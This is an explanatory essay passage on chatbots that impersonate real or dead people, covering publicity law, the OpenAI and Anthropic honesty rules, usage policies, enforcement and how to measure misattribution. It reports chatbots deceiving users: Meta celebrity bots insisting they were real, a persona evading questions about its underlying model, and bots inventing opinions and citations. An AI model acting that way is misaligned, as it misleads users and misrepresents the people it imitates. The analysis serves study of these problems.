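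Many recent laws deal with digital replicas, which they define roughly as realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance. Legislators wrote these laws with actors and singers in mind. Older right-of-publicity laws restrict the commercial use of a person's name as well as their image. The suit against Grammarly's owner relies on these older laws.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects after death | Does it reach text written in their name? |
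|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 50-f | New Yorkers whose name or image had commercial value, for 40 years, with extra rules for performers | Only if someone uses the name on products or to sell things. The replica rules cover voice and image. |
| California Civil Code, section 3344.1 | People whose name or image had commercial value, for 70 years | The same. A 2024 amendment, AB 1836, added voice and image replicas. |
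| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Any individual, for at least 10 years | Only through commercial use of the name. The new rules cover voice and likeness. |
| NO FAKES bill (US Congress) | Any individual, for up to 70 years if heirs renew the right | No. It covers voice and visual likeness. |
| Denmark's proposed Copyright Act amendment (2025) | Anyone, for 50 years | No. It covers realistic imitations of features such as voice and appearance. |
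| China's Civil Code, Article 994 | Anyone with surviving close relatives | Yes, if the text infringes the person's name or reputation. |

The three states also make exceptions for some expression, such as news, commentary, scholarship and parody. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot that teaches a dead author's ideas falls under these exceptions. Unlike the others, Tennessee's law can also make someone liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. The law doesn't obviously cover a program that only writes text in that person's style.

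Another California law, AB 2602, could serve as a model for consent. Under it, a contract can't let a digital replica do work that a person would otherwise have done in person if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the person had no lawyer or union. The law again concerns voice and likeness, but requiring a specific description of the uses would be just as sensible for text.

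Members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES bill in April 2025, and it doesn't appear to have passed by early December 2026. Even if it passes, it won't help Dr. Lind with a text chatbot. The Danish proposal wouldn't either, and it allows satire and parody.

China's rule is the broadest in the table. Article 994 lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents take action against anyone who infringes the person's name, likeness, reputation, honor, privacy or remains. If none of them are alive, other close relatives can act. According to Shi and DiFranzo's study of Zhang, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on September 7, 2026 about AI uses that infringe these interests and what providers must do once notified. Zhang's relatives could therefore have a claim over words alone. They would still have to show an infringement, and Article 994 doesn't specify whether a respectful chatbot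 that occasionally gets his views wrong would count as one.

British law comes closest to addressing invented words. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, people have a right not to be named as the author of a work they didn't write. Alan Clark won partly on this ground. The right lasts for 20 years after death, and whoever administers the estate can enforce it. It applies even if the person isn't famous and no realistic voice is used. Nobody seems to have tested it against a chatbot, and a clear statement that an AI wrote the text might defeat the claim.

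Living people have other options. Binns and Edwards think someone like Reuben Binns could sue for libel over an invented quotation only if it harmed his reputation, and the remark about robots' emotions was harmless in itself. They argue that AI companies probably can't use the legal immunity that protects online platforms, because the model, not the user, produces the words. European data protection law may suit the problem better, since it gives people rights to have false personal data corrected or erased, though how a company would remove one false statement from a language model is less clear.

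Both options largely end at death. English and American law generally don't allow anyone to sue for libel of the dead. The recitals to the EU's data protection regulation also exclude the dead, as Spitale and Germani note, although individual countries may make their own rules. In October 2026, Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School described the law of digital resurrection as "deeply unsettled terrain".

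*Digital twins demand a new social contract*, in Tech Policy Press, proposes adding enforceable rights to Danaher and Nyholm's conditions. For text, such a right would have to cover fabricated opinions that copy no voice or face, without restricting fiction, history or parody like *Hustler*'s. The British rule on false attribution is probably a better starting point than the replica laws, because it depends on whether readers would think the person wrote the words.

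### A former student's chatbot

Suppose Ruth Adler, a historian who lived in New York, died in 2025. Her former student Ben wants to build a free, text-only chatbot that answers students' questions as Adler. He has her three books, her lecture notes and several years of emails among Adler, himself and two colleagues. She once told him to use her notes however he liked.

New York law probably won't stop him. Adler wasn't a performer, her name may have had no commercial value, and he isn't selling anything. That could change if he charged for the chatbot and advertised it under her name, although he could argue that it has educational value. California's law would probably give much the same result. Tennessee's protects people who weren't famous, but when only a name is used, it too mainly covers commercial use. Under the Danish proposal, he could go ahead as long as he didn't imitate her voice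 or face. In China, her children could object to the use of her name or to damage to her reputation. In Britain, her estate could complain if he presented new text as something she had written.

Copyright may give the family more power than any of these. Adler's heirs or publishers probably own the rights to her books and emails, even though Ben has copies. He can discuss her ideas freely, but a chatbot that reproduces long passages could infringe those rights. The two colleagues own the copyright in what they wrote to her, and have their own reasons not to want it repeated to students.

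Adler's remark about the notes doesn't settle the ethical question. Spitale and Germani observe that someone might be happy for relatives to read her diary after her death but not want an AI to produce new statements from it. Adler gave Ben her notes to use, presumably for teaching or research, and may never have imagined a program that speaks as her.

Ben should leave out the emails unless the colleagues and her family agree. He should also ask her family whether she ever said anything about chatbots. If she said no, he shouldn't build the first-person version. If she never mentioned them and her daughter approves, he could let "Adler" explain the books in the first person, with page references. Ben could then answer questions about later events as himself.

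If her daughter refuses, he could still make a chatbot that explains Adler's published work in the third person, because that needs no more permission than writing an article about her. It would be less charming, but a student could learn almost as much from it. He should also choose a date to shut the chatbot down, since he may lose interest in maintaining it long before students stop using it.

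## What do AI companies' own rules allow?

If Ben builds his Ruth Adler chatbot on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, he has to follow that company's rules as well as the law. These companies publish two kinds of rules. One describes how the model should behave, and the company uses it in training. The other, usually called a usage policy, sets out what customers may do with the model, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it.

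A model may comply with requests that its developer's usage policies prohibit. In January 2024 a start-up called Delphi used OpenAI's technology to build Dean.Bot, which talked to voters as Dean Phillips, who was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. A campaign group that supported Phillips had commissioned the chatbot, which told users that it was an AI. After *The Washington Post* wrote about the group, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account for breaking its rules against political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent.

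### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October edition (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's fixed "root" rules come first, then its adjustable system rules, then instructions from developers (for persona chatbots, usually the operators), then those from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

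By default, the model shouldn't mislead the user, the developer or anyone else, either by stating falsehoods or by withholding something that would change their understanding of the truth. This rule, "Do not lie", is user-level, so OpenAI, the developer or the user can override it, but only with an explicit instruction. A separate rule requires factual accuracy, except where a reasonable user wouldn't expect it, as in creative writing or role-play.

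In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article. The model supplies an unemployment rate of 2.3 percent and attributes it to the Ministry of Finance. OpenAI says this isn't lying "if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth", and this user knows the ministry never published the figure.

In another example, a company has built a chatbot named Fred on OpenAI's GPT-4 and wants to hide this from users. When a user who wants the truth asks, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. OpenAI comments that the model should comply with developers "without trying to police the truth", but that using its output to mislead people may violate the usage policies. OpenAI might therefore punish a developer for an instruction that the model should follow.

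OpenAI defends giving developers this much freedom partly by saying it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose customers. This seems reasonable for restrictions, which users notice, but the argument is weaker for invented opinions, because users may never discover that an opinion was invented and the person misrepresented may not be a customer.

### A chatbot told to be a professor

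Suppose Dr. Lind, the nutrition researcher, is a professor, and someone runs a website called Ask Dr. Lind without her involvement. The system prompt is "You are Dr. Lind. Answer questions about nutrition." A student asks whether Dr. Lind recommends a new diet that the real Dr. Lind has never written about.

The prompt tells the model to play a role but doesn't explicitly tell it to mislead anyone, so the rule against lying still applies unless the student has no reasonable expectation of truth. She would know she was getting an imitation if she had typed the same instruction into ChatGPT herself, but on a website with Dr. Lind's name at the top, she could reasonably expect the answers to reflect Dr. Lind's research. On the most natural reading of the October 2025 Spec, the model should tell her that Dr. Lind hasn't addressed this diet and label anything further as a guess.

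OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty supports this reading. It lists private information and "historical counterfactuals" among topics that may have no definitive answer, and the second category would cover what a dead scholar would have thought of a later law. In one example, a user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation. The approved answer reports what sources suggest, adds a reason that "might" also apply, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. An answer violates the guidance if it states Acme's motive as fact or dismisses the whole question as speculation.

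The Acme answer is a good example of how to mark a claim about an organization as an inference. However, the model gives it in the third person, and expressing uncertainty is only a guideline. An instruction to speak as Acme's confident chief executive may override that guideline, even if the developer never mentions uncertainty. The rule against lying would still apply, but the model would have to recognize that a confident guess about Acme's motives can mislead people.

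If the website's operator adds, "Never admit that Dr. Lind hasn't addressed a subject, and never mention that she isn't involved," the instruction is as explicit as Fred's. Fred only avoids a question, so the example doesn't show how OpenAI would want the model to handle a made-up medical opinion, and other rules might stop a dangerous one. But the honesty rule itself permits lying when someone with the authority to request it does so explicitly. Dr. Lind would then have to rely mostly on the usage policies, which OpenAI can enforce only if it finds out.

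Some protections for people outside the conversation are root rules, which no developer can override. The model must not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online, and must respect creators' intellectual property. This edition gives weaker protection to Dr. Lind's opinions than to private information such as her home phone number.

The Spec also bans white lies by default. In OpenAI's example, a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model may offer sympathy, but it shouldn't say "I'm sure she'll forgive you", because it can't predict what she will do. A griefbot that tells a granddaughter "I forgive you" in her dead grandmother's voice gives similar reassurance with even less evidence. The Spec seems to allow this if the granddaughter set up the role-play, until she sincerely asks whether her grandmother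 forgave her.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI replaced this text on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and that it has reorganized the Spec around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

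The change probably makes little difference to Dr. Lind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The levels of authority are basically the same, and users can still explicitly override user-level rules. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A chatbot speaking as a real professor is a difficult case because the model has to weigh the operator's wishes against what the student is likely to believe.

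Two recent changes could help her indirectly. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). This matters when a student begins, "As you wrote in your paper on fasting," because a chatbot that plays along may credit Dr. Lind with a paper that doesn't exist. In a passage of the October edition quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI also warns the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI wrote this about users, but the reasoning applies equally well to Dr. Lind, since a model's prediction of what she would think of the diet doesn't mean she has decided.

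### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution as a crucial part of training, but adds that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". OpenAI admits in the October 2025 Spec that its production models don't yet fully reflect it. The constitution and the Spec are therefore better evidence of what the companies want than of what a given chatbot will do.

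*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) sets a stricter honesty standard than OpenAI does. It says Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, including through white lies or false impressions created by selective framing. A simulated Henry Ford that mentioned his apology for antisemitism but not his Nazi medal could violate this standard.

The standard applies to sincere assertions. Claude isn't lying when it argues an assigned side, writes a persuasive essay or takes part in role-play that the user has set up. This exception depends on who started the performance, while OpenAI's depends on what a reasonable user expects. A person who asks Claude to play Darwin has set up a role-play, but the student on Ask Dr. Lind hasn't, because the operator wrote the prompt, which she may never have seen.

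Operators may still give Claude a persona with another name and personality, and they may keep secret which model their product runs on. Claude can decline to say which model it is, but it shouldn't deny being Claude, so Fred's claim not to know probably wouldn't be allowed.

The firmest rule, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, is that Claude should never deny being an AI to a user who "sincerely wants to know", even while playing a "non-Claude AI persona". Operators can't override it. The word "sincerely" leaves room for fiction. If a suspect in a user's detective story asks "Are you human?", the user probably wants the next line of the story. Claude has to judge from the context whether the question is sincere.

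Under this rule, Dr. Lind's readers learn only that they are talking to an AI, which is one of the four things they need to know. The rule on personas also fits her case poorly, because she has her own opinions, while a persona such as a shopping assistant named "Aria" has only those the operator and the model give it. The rule doesn't cover what Claude should do when it doesn't know Dr. Lind's opinions, or whether the operator needs her permission.

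Anthropic's general ban on deception probably fills part of this gap. A student who thinks an invented recommendation is Dr. Lind's own has a false belief about a real person that Claude helped create. An operator could reply that a notice on the page makes the whole conversation a performance. The constitution relies more on character and judgment than on fixed rules, as Mowshowitz notes, so Claude has to decide which view is right in each case. That flexibility helps in new cases, but makes it harder for Dr. Lind to predict how Claude will use her name.

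Neither company lets the person or organization being represented instruct the model. OpenAI's rules give that authority to OpenAI, developers and users, and Anthropic's give it to Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should also consider other people's interests, so it may give Dr. Lind's objection some weight. But she would have to join the conversation as a user to raise it, and the model would have no easy way to check who she was.

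### What customers may do

It makes some sense for companies to cover permission in their customer rules. A model can't check whether Mark Sewards commissioned AI Mark, and if it refused to speak as anyone without proof of permission, it would block him along with the impostors. A company can at least ask a customer for the contract. A model is better placed to avoid inventing opinions, because it can compare an answer with the documents it has, whether or not anyone gave permission.

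All five companies in the table restrict impersonation of living people. The wording dates from 2024 and 2025. Meta's wording comes from its use policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download.

| Company | Dead people | Organizations | What makes it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; an earlier version named them | Consent, if a likeness could confuse people about what is real |
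| Anthropic | Not mentioned | Yes, as "real entities" | Consent or a legal right |
| Character.AI | Not mentioned | Yes, as "any person or entity" | Not stated |
| Meta (Llama) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Consent, authorization or a legal right |
| Google | Yes | Not mentioned | Explicit disclosure, or no intent to deceive |

Google's clause is the only one of the five that mentions the dead, but it doesn't require anyone's consent. An operator could probably comply by stating clearly that an AI is imitating Dr. Lind. Anthropic and Meta require consent or a legal right, but this may not be stricter in practice. If the law in much of the United States doesn't stop someone from making a free text chatbot of Dr. Lind, an operator there could argue that they have a legal right to make one.

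Anthropic's clause comes closest to addressing misattribution because it covers impersonating real entities to falsely attribute content, but it seems aimed at customers who deceive on purpose. Anysphere didn't intend its support bot to invent a login policy, and the bot was speaking for Anysphere itself, so an impersonation rule is the wrong way to address that kind of mistake.

These policies are agreements between a company and its customers. Dr. Lind can report the chatbot, but she isn't a party to the agreement and usually couldn't make the company enforce it. She would need a legal claim of her own, or a company that acts on her complaint.

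### Sora and Martin Luther King Jr.

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, on September 30, 2025. Living people had to record themselves and give permission before others could put them in a video, but users could depict historical figures without anyone's permission. Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., including one in which he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King publicly asked people to stop.

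On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that OpenAI had paused videos of him at the estate's request. The company acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likenesses are used. Other estates and authorized representatives could also ask it to exclude someone. OpenAI had earlier offered this option for "recently deceased" people without defining the term, and King had been dead for 57 years.

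Under this approach, a company assumes permission until someone objects, as Grammarly's owner did with Expert Review. This suits a company that wants to offer thousands of familiar names, and it prevents an estate from blocking all portrayals of a historical figure in advance. But someone has to watch for portrayals of a dead person in order to object to them. King's estate is well organized and experienced at controlling the use of his words, whereas Drew Crecente learned about the chatbot of his murdered daughter from an automatic alert.

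It would work even less well for text. People shared Sora videos publicly, so King's family could see what users were making him say, but a conversation with a simulated King is usually private. Excluding him removes accurate portrayals, such as a video in which he reads a speech he really gave, along with insulting ones. The announcement didn't offer estates a way to correct the words without excluding the person entirely.

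OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, so the policy had little time to develop. The agreement with King's estate covered only video and gave the estate no say over a text chatbot that answers as him.

### Do companies enforce their rules?

The best-documented failure is at Meta, whose AI Studio tool lets users build chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters reported finding dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of celebrities such as Taylor Swift and Anne Hathaway without permission. During several weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted that they were the real people. Meta's rules for the tool banned "direct impersonation", and a spokesman said celebrity characters were acceptable if labeled as parodies, but some of the chatbots had no such label.

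A Meta employee had made at least three of the chatbots, including two of Swift. That employee's chatbots, not all of which imitated celebrities, had received more than 10 million interactions. After Reuters pointed out the celebrity chatbots, Meta deleted about a dozen of them shortly before the story was published.

Character.AI's record is similar, since outsiders found the chatbots of Jennifer Crecente and the other dead teenagers. These cases don't show how many chatbots the company removed before outsiders noticed them, because a removed chatbot leaves little for journalists to find.

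In a more systematic 2025 study by the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, researchers posing as children spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI chatbots and recorded 669 harmful interactions. Some chatbots used the names of celebrities, including the actor Timothée Chalamet, which shows that such personas were still on the site a year after the Crecente case. The study's figures don't show what share of characters were unauthorized, because the researchers counted harmful exchanges and chose chatbots likely to interest children.

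Nobody seems to have published that figure for a large platform. An auditor could draw a random sample of characters, identify those with real people's names, and ask the people or their estates whether they had agreed. The auditor could then report the unauthorized characters to the company and record how many it removed and how long that took. Some of the reports should come from ordinary accounts, because a company may respond faster to a journalist or a lawyer than to a bereaved father.

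Such an audit would miss private chatbots and those that run on downloaded models. Meta can forbid impersonation in Llama's use policy, but it cannot see how people use copies on their own computers. The same is true of a colleague's "skill" that somebody installs at home. Only the model's behavior can protect the colleague there, and the person running the model can change that behavior by retraining it.

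## How can the rate of misattribution be measured?

Anyone who can talk to a chatbot can test how often it misattributes statements, without access to the underlying model or help from the operator. Testers ask it a set of questions and check every claim it makes in the represented party's name against the record. The result depends heavily on what they accept as the record, which questions they ask and how they count the claims.

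### Setting up the test

Suppose some testers want to examine Ask Dr. Lind, the unauthorized nutrition chatbot. They first define the record of her views, which might include her own books, papers and interviews up to June 30, 2026, but not other people's summaries of them. They need a cut-off date because Dr. Lind is still giving interviews. Without one, an opinion the chatbot invented in June would count as a misattribution in July but as accurate once she expressed it in August. They also need a rule for changes of mind. If she recommended low-fat diets in 2005 and withdrew the advice in 2018, a chatbot that says "I recommend low-fat diets" contradicts the record.

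The chatbot's documents should stop at the same date. In *TimeChara*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) had models play 14 characters from four series of novels, each at a fixed point in the story. A first-year Harry Potter, for instance, shouldn't know whom he will marry. GPT-4 Turbo correctly handled 46.5 percent of questions about the character's future with no documents, 33.5 percent when it could retrieve passages from anywhere in the series, and 50 percent when the researchers blocked later passages. If Ask Dr. Lind can search the web and the testers can't turn this off, they should extend the record to the day of the test.

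The testers then write their questions. Some should have an answer in the record, such as whether Dr. Lind thinks people should eat breakfast. Others should have none, such as what she thinks of a diet she has never discussed. These take longest to write, because somebody has to search the whole record to make sure the answer isn't there. The rest should include a false assumption, such as a question about why she recommended twenty-hour fasts in a paper that doesn't exist. The testers should finish the questions before they see any replies, or they may favor ones they already know the chatbot gets wrong.

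### Splitting replies into claims

A reply can be partly right, so the testers give each claim in it one of four labels. Suppose the chatbot answers, "My 2019 book recommends oats. I'd avoid the new diet, because it's low in fiber." This reply makes at least three claims about Dr. Lind: what her book recommends, what she thinks of the diet, and why.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
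| Supported | The record contains the statement, or the claim is a faithful paraphrase of it. | "My 2019 book recommends oats." (It does.) |
| Marked inference | The reply presents the claim as a guess, and the record leaves the question open. | "I haven't written about this diet. My guess is that I'd worry about the fiber." |
| Unsupported | Nothing in the record backs the claim. | "I'd avoid the new diet." |
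| Contradicted | The record shows otherwise. | "I've always told people to skip breakfast." (She recommends eating it.) |

The misattribution rate is the share of attributed claims with either of the last two labels:

**misattribution rate = (unsupported + contradicted) ÷ all attributed claims**

It isn't always obvious what to count as an attributed claim. In first-person mode the chatbot says everything as Dr. Lind, including that oats contain fiber, which any nutritionist would say. The testers could leave such common knowledge out or count it separately, but they have to decide in advance, because including it would make the rate look lower. People may still disagree about particular sentences. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026), annotators examined scientific texts written by language models and struggled to agree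 on which claims were worth checking. So two people should independently split some of the replies into claims and label them, and the testers should publish how often the two agreed.

### A worked example

Suppose the testers ask 200 questions and find 600 attributed claims in the replies. All the numbers here are invented.

| Kind of question | Questions | Claims | Supported | Marked inference | Unsupported | Contradicted | Misattribution rate |
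|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the record | 100 | 330 | 300 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 7% |
| No answer in the record | 60 | 180 | 66 | 42 | 66 | 6 | 40% |
| False premise | 40 | 90 | 54 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 27% |
| All | 200 | 600 | 420 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 20% |

The overall rate is (90 + 30) ÷ 600, or 20 percent. But an operator who asked only questions that the record answers could truthfully advertise a rate of 7 percent for the same chatbot, so anyone who publishes an overall rate should also publish the rate for each kind of question.

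The chatbot could also get a low rate by refusing to answer. If it refused every question, it would make no attributed claims and score zero, but it would be useless. The testers should therefore report how many of the answerable questions it answered. If Ask Dr. Lind answered 90 of the 100, its result would be "20 percent misattribution, 90 percent answered". Without the second figure, a rival with 5 percent misattribution might look much better even if it had answered only 30.

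Padding also lowers the rate. If the chatbot added 200 true but trivial claims about Dr. Lind's degrees and book titles, its rate would fall from 20 to 15 percent, even though it still made the same 120 misattributions. To guard against this, the testers can also measure the share of replies that contain at least one misattribution. If the 120 were spread over 70 replies, that share would be 35 percent.

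### How precise is the 20 percent?

A different set of 200 questions would have given a somewhat different rate. The standard error measures how much the rate would typically vary between such sets. If the 600 claims were independent, it would be the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 600, or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate, would then run from about 17 to 23 percent.

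However, claims in the same reply usually aren't independent. A chatbot that invents Dr. Lind's opinion of a diet will probably also invent her reasons, and perhaps a study she did on it. Testers learn less about the chatbot from three such claims than from three claims in separate replies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors here. These match ordinary standard errors when the claims within each reply are unrelated, and count each reply as a single observation when its claims are always either all correct or all wrong.

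*GYROval* (2026) quotes a formula from survey research for how much this matters. The formula multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the average number of claims per reply and ρ is how similar claims in the same reply are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With three claims per reply and a ρ of 0.5, the variance doubles, and the interval widens to about 15.5 to 24.5 percent. With a ρ of 1, the 600 claims provide only as much information as 200 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 14.5 to 25.5 percent.

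Testers can avoid estimating ρ by resampling. A computer draws 200 replies at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results gives the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formulas when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. A journalist who tries 15 questions on a chatbot can therefore show that it misattributes but can't say much about how often.

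### When an AI model does the labeling

Labeling 600 claims by hand takes days, so many testers will have another language model do it. That model, usually called a judge, makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it flags 90 percent of the real misattributions (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 95 percent of the acceptable claims (its specificity). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians developed for imperfect medical tests:

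**true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

If the 20 percent came from this judge, the corrected rate is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 17.6 percent, which is about 106 real misattributions among the 600 claims. The judge would flag about 95 of these and about 25 of the 494 acceptable claims, for a total of 120.

The correction matters more when misattributions are rare. If only 1 percent of a chatbot's claims were misattributions, this judge would flag almost 6 percent, and most of those flags would be false alarms. An operator that had almost eliminated the problem would appear to have made much less progress than it had.

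People have to label some claims by hand to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and a small sample gives only rough estimates. If the testers had checked 100 real misattributions and 100 acceptable claims, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from about 11 to 23 percent, even if the claims were independent. Most of the added uncertainty comes from specificity, because most claims are acceptable and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. The testers would therefore do better to spend more of their effort on labeling acceptable claims.

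A judge may also be better at grading one chatbot than another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures this with sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using the judge's accuracy on one model to correct the rates for both can make the better model look worse. At 0.09 the correction is of little use anyway, because every percentage point of error in the observed rate becomes about 11 points in the corrected one. Testers who compare two chatbots should check the judge's grades by hand for each one.

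In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) had three judges assess the same answers from five models about contested historical events. One judge found that between 7.9 and 28.5 percent of each model's answers weren't closer to the factual account than to the revisionist one. Another put the range at 18.1 to 39.1 percent. All three judges agreed on which model was best and which was worst. So an uncorrected AI judge may be good enough for ranking chatbots when the gaps between them are large, but its percentages shouldn't be taken literally.

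Judges are more accurate when they are given the relevant part of the record. Ahn and colleagues tested a judge on 300 replies that they had labeled themselves. It was much more accurate when they told it what the character should know than when they didn't. A judge without the record may make the same mistakes about Dr. Lind as the chatbot, especially if both run on the same model.

### What role-play and citation tests measure

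Existing benchmarks cover parts of this procedure. Tests based on party questionnaires and European Parliament votes come with a ready-made record, but they cover only positions on a fixed list of issues. Role-play benchmarks mostly test what a character could know. The one by Han and colleagues is good at showing whether a model declines a question outside its character's knowledge, but it is multiple-choice. A user who asks Dr. Lind about a diet doesn't offer her "I cannot answer that question" as an option, and a partial answer or a labeled guess can't earn credit on a multiple-choice test. Han and colleagues plan to add open-ended conversations.

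Some role-play scores may even reward the wrong behavior. Besides testing characters' knowledge, Ahn and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate how well each reply fit the character's personality, on a scale of 1 to 7. Among the methods they tried with GPT-4 Turbo, unrestricted retrieval got the highest personality rating (6.55) and the lowest score on questions about the character's future. GPT-4 Turbo seemed to give higher ratings to characters who talked freely, whether or not they could have known what they were saying. The researchers' own method checked whether a question concerned the character's future and, if so, instructed the model not to answer it. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on those questions to 92.5 percent, but its personality rating fell to 6.27. These models are from 2023 and 2024, but an operator who picks a chatbot on personality ratings alone could still choose one that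 claims knowledge its character couldn't have.

Audits of invented citations come closer to measuring misattribution, because they check real output against an outside record. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models, many of them small or dated, for references on topics in four academic fields. They produced 69,557 citations, which a program looked up in three scholarly databases. The share it couldn't confirm ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Another model with web search rechecked 75 of the citations classed as invented and found that 8 were real, so the true rates of invention are probably somewhat lower.

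GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many citations as some other models did for the same prompts. It may have been more selective, which is useful, though perhaps less so to a reader who needs a long reading list. Every model's rate of invented citations was 12 to 24 percentage points higher when it was asked for recent references than for classic ones. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the models gave any. So a chatbot's rate of invented citations depends a lot on what its users ask for.

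Abu Ahmad and colleagues designed a metric, CiteVal, to compare models that give different numbers of citations. It combines precision (P), the share of a reply's citations that exist, with recall (R), the number that exist divided by 5 and capped at 1. Five was the median number of citations per reply in their study. The score is the harmonic mean, 2PR ÷ (P + R), which is low if either P or R is low. Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web, averaged 0.451, GPT-4o-mini 0.257, and the small science model SciTulu-7B 0.013.

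Recall prevents a model from getting a perfect score with one safe citation, but it also makes CiteVal a poor measure of harm. A reply with two citations, both real, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so it scores 0.57. A reply with twenty citations, ten of them invented, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67. The second reply scores higher, though it is surely worse for anyone whose name is on the invented papers.

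Neither method reliably checks who wrote the cited work. CiteVal checks only whether the title or the identifying number exists. Naser's program gives up to 60 points for a matching title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and accepts any citation that scores at least 80, so one with the right title and year but the wrong authors would pass. If Ask Dr. Lind credited Dr. Lind with a rival's paper, both methods could count the citation as real. Both would also accept a citation of her own paper for advice it doesn't contain.

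Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) tested authorship in *Dreaming Up Authors* by giving three models the titles of 9,108 papers and asking who wrote them. Their main error rate is the number of invented and missing names divided by the number of different names across the real and generated lists. If Lind, Okafor and Ruiz wrote a paper and the model names Lind, Okafor and Chen, then Chen is invented and Ruiz is missing, so the error rate is two out of four, or 50 percent. Error rates were above 98 percent for the least-cited papers and below 37 percent for the most-cited. A chatbot's average error rate for famous scholars is therefore a poor guide to its error rate for a lesser-known one, so Dr. Lind needs a test that uses her own record.

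### Why passing for someone isn't enough

Imitation tests measure whether people can tell a chatbot from the person it imitates. In the Personal Imitation Game, published in November 2026, Wellyanto and colleagues found that friends of the lead author often couldn't. In another part of the study, the chatbot took his place against a friend who was trying to impersonate him, and the judges picked the chatbot as the real one in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds this could easily be luck, but the chatbot could at least compete seriously with people who had known him for years.

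The players discussed how to save a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or defuse a bomb in a museum. These topics got people talking but gave the chatbot little chance to misstate the lead author's opinions. When the researchers interviewed earlier all-human groups, most said they had relied on word choice, typing habits and signs of conscientiousness or extraversion, and they rarely mentioned values or preferences. One person who talked to the chatbot did notice that it ignored an insult, whereas the real man "would've pushed back". The researchers leave the question of how accurately the chatbot represents him to future work.

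The result also depends on who is judging. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several imitations of a volunteer from ten years of private messages. Five strangers and seven acquaintances then ranked the imitations' replies alongside the volunteer's own. The strangers picked one system's replies as the real ones more often than the volunteer's, while the acquaintances picked the volunteer's most often. In *IMPersona* (2025), people who knew the imitated person chatted for three minutes and then judged whether they had been talking to that person or to an AI. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, the best system passed as the person 44.4 percent of the time.

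A less accurate reply can be more convincing, as one question in the study by Guo and colleagues shows. Asked whether they preferred big cities or smaller ones, the volunteer chose big cities. One system answered that both had their own appeal and asked, "What about you?" Another said it leaned toward big cities for their opportunities but sometimes wanted a small town's quiet. The second system had the volunteer's preference roughly right, but people ranked its reply last, behind the one that expressed no preference, probably because the evasive reply sounded more like the volunteer.

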